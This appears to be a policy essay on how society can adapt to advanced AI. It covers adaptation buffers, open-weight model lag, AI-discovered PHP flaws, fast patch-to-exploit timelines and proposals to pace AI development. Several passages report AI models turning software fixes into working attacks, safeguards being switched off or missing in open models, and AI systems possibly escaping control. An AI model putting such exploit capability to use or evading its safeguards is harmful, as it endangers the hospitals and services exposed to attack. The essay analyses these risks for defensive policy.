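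A state can undermine stability by trying to protect itself. A perfect missile shield, for example, would let its owner attack without fearing retaliation. American missile defences, and the United States' withdrawal from the treaty limiting them, seem to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences cannot stop. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid some ways of protecting AI projects against sabotage, because rivals could see these measures as a drastic escalation. Even shelters can weaken deterrence because, as Wohlstetter noted, quite modest civil defence might make the damage from ten bombs tolerable.

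Most ways of making a society more resilient are much less alarming. Mueller, in another chapter of the volume, points out that they add little offensive power, though a state that makes itself as safe as possible cannot also reassure a rival by staying vulnerable. Hospital generators, for example, would help people through a cyberattack without making it safer for their government to start a war. Mueller considers the ability to trace covert attacks clearly desirable. Threats of retaliation may do little to deter a rival that expects its attack to stay secret.

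He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate how much AI will increase its military power, since a rival that believes a breakthrough is coming may attack even if none is. Governments have limited control over such beliefs, because AI companies attract investment by promising dramatic results.

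## Whether society can adapt as fast as AI advances

Hospital generators and secure software do not alarm rivals, but they help only if people install them before someone can cause the harm they guard against. There may be little time to do this, because an AI capability that only a leading company has this year may be cheap enough for almost anyone to use next year.

### The case for adaptation

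Most efforts to manage the dangers of advanced AI try to control which systems developers build and who can use them. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or offer it only through a service the developer monitors. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that society also needs to adapt. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread.

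They think control will become less effective partly because training costs keep falling. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By one count, 29 organisations have trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 used. Safeguards also fail, because some developers leave them out, users can cheaply strip them from downloaded models, and thieves could steal a model that its developer meant to keep private. Restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. A filter on virology, for example, may hinder students and vaccine researchers as well as terrorists.

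Later tests support the point about safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks that testers set.

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm as a chain of events. Developers build a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation can interrupt any of the last three steps.

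| Threat | Avoid the dangerous use | Defend against the first harm | Remedy the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake media in an election | criminalise election interference | tools that detect AI-generated content | open investigations and, in extreme cases, a new vote |
| Terrorist cyberattacks on infrastructure | agreements between countries to catch and prosecute attackers | AI that finds and repairs flaws | backup power and rehearsed repair plans |
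| AI making major decisions without effective oversight | limits on automation in high-stakes roles | human approval and strict audits | removing harmful AI systems from their roles |

The last remedy would fail if people had already lost their influence in the way *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for what other writers call adaptive capacity. In their account, a resilient society can keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. They warn that AI may create problems faster than society can complete these steps, and that some damage may be irreversible if nobody stops it in time.

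Road safety shows that adaptation can work, but also that it can take decades. According to AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving all helped. The decline began more than 60 years after the British royal commission that had worried about dust.

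### How long the adaptation buffer lasts

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. She thinks governments should use this time to prepare, because they can't restrict a fixed level of capability forever. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI models that can help a novice attack a power grid similarly become cheaper to build, so a permanent ban would grow more intrusive and less effective over time.

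A rough measure of the buffer is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best models that companies keep under their own control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates this lag for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives separate figures for hacking and for overall ability. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated an overall figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

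| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | overall | 4 months on average since January |
| Raschka, December 2026 | overall | about 3 months |

These groups used different tests, so the table doesn't show that the buffer halved between October and December. The buffer may be longer than any of these figures, because the leading companies have stronger models they haven't released. But hospitals and power companies can't use that extra time unless the developers warn them. A theft or leak could also end the buffer suddenly.

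Toner suggests that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a dangerous capability, or researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier, so that preparation starts before it exists. Suppose a hospital needs one month to learn of a new threat, three to find the money and five to replace its vulnerable equipment. With a buffer of six and a half months, it would be exposed for two and a half. Forecasting the threat two and a half months sooner would protect the hospital as well as delaying the release by the same amount. As with an unstable aircraft, the result depends on how fast the danger grows compared with how fast people respond.

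Toner does not promise that adaptation will work, and she wouldn't like society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and a crisis between major powers. Her argument covers only people who misuse AI. She is less confident that adaptation would help if AI systems escaped control, because societies have long experience of criminals acquiring better tools but none of machines more capable than people.

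### Slow adoption and fast attacks

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will have decades to adjust, because building products and changing how organisations operate takes longer than improving AI itself. Electric power barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

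Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast of slow adoption has so far held up well for most work but badly for programming. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replied with figures from 2025, when the coding tool Cursor claimed a million daily users and Microsoft's chief executive said AI was writing 30 per cent of the company's code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The wider economy has changed much less. Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, cites average economic growth and American unemployment below 5 per cent.

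That exception is awkward for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders both rely on programming. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to change its habits. The slow adoption that protects workers from sudden unemployment may therefore leave defenders behind. A hospital that takes three years to approve a new scheduling system may be just as slow to approve new security software.

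Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience depends less on slow adoption than on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone could get them for free. Defenders gained more from these tools, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. But Kapoor and Narayanan also recall a time in the early internet when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and they do not expect the AI transition to be smooth.

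They oppose restricting access as the main defence because a society that relies on it will have no other defence if a model leaks or a breakthrough makes training much cheaper. They would rather have many defences, such as rewards for people who report flaws in hospital software and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Their first essay adopts a definition of resilience that requires a system's core values and functions to survive while the system changes, but doesn't require stability or equilibrium.

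The essay also recommends measures including competition between developers and the open release of models. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, though they doubt such an AI is coming. They therefore advise governments to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. Toner's position is easier to combine with other forecasts, because a short delay in releasing a dangerous capability is useful whether AI progress is fast or slow.

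### The software flaws of autumn 2026

In October 2026 governments and companies rushed to repair critical flaws in PHP, a programming language vital to about 70 per cent of the world's websites. AI agents had helped to find the flaws, apparently before any attacker did. McHugh and Burrows (2026) report in *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* that two of the flaws could have let attackers take over a web server without a password. Some flaws were more than a decade old. OpenAI had led two months of work on repairs with security companies and researchers. In a public warning on 21 October, the FBI advised operators to take their websites offline if they couldn't update them immediately. Britain's government said some limited services might go offline during the work, but no large critical ones.

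Defenders used a new capability first, prepared in private and had a crude but safe fallback for anyone who wasn't ready, which is close to what Toner recommends. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, reports that some people were calling the disclosures "Black October". Ball, who works at OpenAI, expects other dangerous capabilities to bring their own urgent projects, which will overlap.

Publishing a software fix creates a new danger, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. This used to require scarce experts. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's Mythos model studied fixes for 21 flaws in the core of Windows. It produced its first demonstration attack within 31 minutes and built eight full attacks, the slowest in 5.7 hours. Anthropic found that its public models could also do some of this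 when researchers switched off the models' safeguards.

The buffer for this capability was short. Less than five months after the Axios report, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had done something similar with Firefox. Firefox's developers had published the code of some security fixes before sending the updates to users, and the model used those fixes to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

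Two other reports help compare the speeds of attack and repair. Digital Today reports how soon after disclosure a flaw in each of two software tools, Marimo and Langflow, was first used in a real attack. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes the custom of giving a software maker up to 90 days to issue a fix before whoever found the flaw makes it public.

| Event | Time |
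|---|---|
| Mythos turns a Windows fix into a full attack | up to 5.7 hours |
| Attackers use the Marimo flaw after its disclosure | 9 hours 41 minutes |
| Attackers use the Langflow flaw after its disclosure | 20 hours |
| OpenAI and its partners work on PHP before the public warning | about 2 months |
| A software maker issues a fix, by custom | up to 90 days |
| Open-weight models catch up in hacking | 6 to 7 months |

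If a software maker learns of a flaw as soon as the best private models can find it, the maker usually has time to write a fix before open models can find it too. The organisations that use the software have much less time, perhaps only hours between the publication of the fix and the first attack. Yet before installing the fix, they often need to test it to avoid crashes and schedule a time to switch their systems off.

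### When hurried repairs cause failures

Adapting quickly can also cause failures. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. One security executive told Reuters, the newspaper's source, that emergency fixes were going into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and that changes on this scale were themselves a cause of failure.

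A series of outages that month seemed to fit this explanation. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault also grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours on 13 November, the longest such stoppage in 25 years.

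The evidence that hurried patching caused these failures is thin. The government and several companies said there was no sign that the outages were linked. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, before the PHP warning, and said AI had not caused the problem. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. Only the NSA's outage has a clear connection to the patching, because the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems had failed to restart after PHP repairs, though the agency itself mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance.

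Even so, organisations have to choose between installing a fix quickly and testing it first. Suppose an untested fix has a 10 per cent chance of causing an outage that does 10 units of damage, and ten days of testing would remove that risk. If attackers have a 1 per cent chance each day of exploiting the flaw and doing 100 units of damage, waiting leads to about 9.6 units of damage on average, compared with 1 for installing at once, so the organisation should install the fix immediately.

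But attackers ignore most flaws. The Straits Times reports 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers are known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4 per cent. If the organisation knows only that a flaw has a 1.4 per cent chance of attracting attackers, the expected loss from waiting falls to about 0.13 units, and testing is the better choice. Identifying the flaws attackers will use may therefore help more than installing every fix faster. The share of flaws used could rise, however, since cheaper attacks may lead criminals to use flaws they once ignored.

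Experts disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, told the Associated Press that AI was better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. Anne Neuberger, a former White House security official, told Reuters that AI was more valuable to defenders. Both could be right, because AI may help a bank that can install fixes quickly and hurt a small clinic that can't.

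### What people are building

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, have called on organisations to prepare for faster attacks. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the newsletter Risky Business, interprets this as an admission that governments can no longer keep AI's hacking abilities away from criminals. Preparation is at an early stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by experts from many countries, found that efforts to make societies resilient to AI are uneven and largely untested.

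The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind OpenAI, has one of the larger resilience programmes. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation plans to direct much of the cybersecurity money to organisations that can't afford to protect themselves, which makes sense if small clinics are in more danger than banks. Total spending indicates how much effort is being made, but it doesn't show whether a hospital could keep working through an attack.

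In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), a researcher at RAND, makes an economic case for such spending. Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued about other complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. A country should then care about its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents. Suppose one country starts using advanced AI now and gains 100 units a year but loses 60 to accidents. A second country starts two years later, gains the same 100 and loses only 30. The second country's total net gain will overtake the first's before the end of the fifth year.

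This argument could persuade governments that care more about competition than safety. But Jackson's evidence is a set of hypothetical futures that all assume AI brings large benefits. The argument also fails if the first country can use its two-year lead to dominate the second.

### Whether a resilience score could be a target

A government needs indicators to tell whether such programmes work. Gandhi and colleagues' Societal Capacity Assessment Framework has indicators of coping capacity, adaptive capacity and vulnerability. Vulnerability means the conditions that make harm to a country more likely or more severe, such as heavy dependence on one network.

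The indicators are useful for finding gaps, but a single total score would be a poor target. A country with 80 points for coping and 20 for adapting would have the same average as one with 50 for each, though the first might survive one attack and never fix the weakness that allowed it. Officials would also be tempted to improve whatever is easiest to count. They could publish ten emergency plans in a month, but training enough engineers to carry out one of them might take years.

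A score for a country's present condition doesn't measure whether it can adapt quickly enough. A country could keep the same score for three years while the adaptation buffer shrank from ten months to four, leaving it in more danger. A better target might be the number of days nine out of ten hospitals need to install an emergency fix and return to normal work. Officials could measure this in unannounced drills and compare it with the latest estimate of the buffer. The drills would cover only one kind of threat, so officials would need other tests for pandemics, fraud and job losses.

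### Who pays for adaptation

Kapoor and Narayanan consider it an advantage that resilience puts no costs on AI companies. They argue that criminals cause the harm, and that restricting a general tool also takes it away from people who use it well. But avoiding those costs also gives developers a reason to prefer adaptation to limits on their products. If a company profits from releasing a model while hospitals and schools pay for the defences it makes necessary, the company may release it even when doing so leaves society worse off overall.

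Zaremba replies to this suspicion in his essay. OpenAI's early staff believed that a good outcome depended mainly on making AI systems do what people intend. Zaremba still considers this critical, but now thinks it is only part of what society needs, because no general-purpose technology has ever become safe on its own. Electricity became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and a national code.

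The comparison is fair, but it supports duties on developers as well. Manufacturers had to insulate the wires and build equipment that passed the tests, rather than leaving householders to protect themselves. Some AI developers accept part of the burden, as OpenAI did in the work on PHP. The foundation also expects to spend $25 billion on resilience and medical research in the coming years. But this spending is voluntary, and the foundation chooses what to fund.

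Adaptation also relies on public institutions that may not be ready. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that the American government would have to pass laws, allocate money and coordinate many agencies, which it does badly, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They therefore argue for improving ordinary policymaking. If that takes longer than the buffer allows, the hospitals and schools will be exposed, and the developers will have less reason than anyone else to slow down.

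### Slowing the change itself

Some developers now propose slowing AI's advance. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI companies agree to limit the intelligence of their systems, with safeguards in place before each increase. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and as people's own capabilities grew, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

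On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new leading model to help improve later ones.

Companies can't keep to a limit on intelligence unless they can measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word (or part of a word) that actually comes next at each of N places in a text, then

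perplexity = exp[−(1/N)(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)]

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid models whose perplexity fell below some value.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. A speed limit based on perplexity would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A company could then make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so the limit could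 leave the most dangerous kinds of progress unrestricted.

### Whether pacing aims at stability or buys time

Pacing could help with the overlapping emergencies that Ball expects. Suppose a government team needs six months to prepare for each new dangerous capability and can handle only one at a time, and criminals get each capability seven months after it first appears.

| A new capability appears | First defence ready after | Second | Third | Fourth |
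|---|---|---|---|---|
| every 4 months | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| every 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

If a new capability appears every four months, only the first defence is ready in time, and the delays get longer because unfinished work piles up. Lengthening the buffer from seven months to ten would allow the second and third defences to be ready in time, but not the fourth. If capabilities appeared every six months instead, the team could keep up indefinitely, even with a seven-month buffer. A second team would also solve the problem, if the government could find enough experts.

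A slowdown by only one company may do less. If the leading developer waits six weeks and the makers of open-weight models don't, a buffer of six and a half months would shrink to about five by the time the leader's next model appears. The buffer would shrink less if the followers learn mainly by copying the leader, since they would then have to wait too. Better protection against theft, one of Anthropic's reasons for the delay, would also help preserve the buffer.

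Neither proposal tries to keep society as it is. Altman also wants to keep building smarter AI, and Anthropic's delay ends whether or not hospitals have used the time to prepare. The delay gives time for adaptation, starting with Anthropic's own security. OpenAI's proposal aims more at stability, in that it keeps people in control of systems that may come to exceed them. The limit on how far AI may exceed people can rise only when safeguards are ready.

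A limit that rises only when safeguards are adequate is safer than a fixed delay if the safeguards take longer than expected to develop. But the limit could become permanent if the safeguards never proved adequate, and pacing would then become a form of stability. Companies that lose money while they wait have an interest in declaring the safeguards adequate, so they are poor judges of when to raise the limit. An outside body could decide instead, but it would need access to unreleased models and the authority to stop a company that disagreed.
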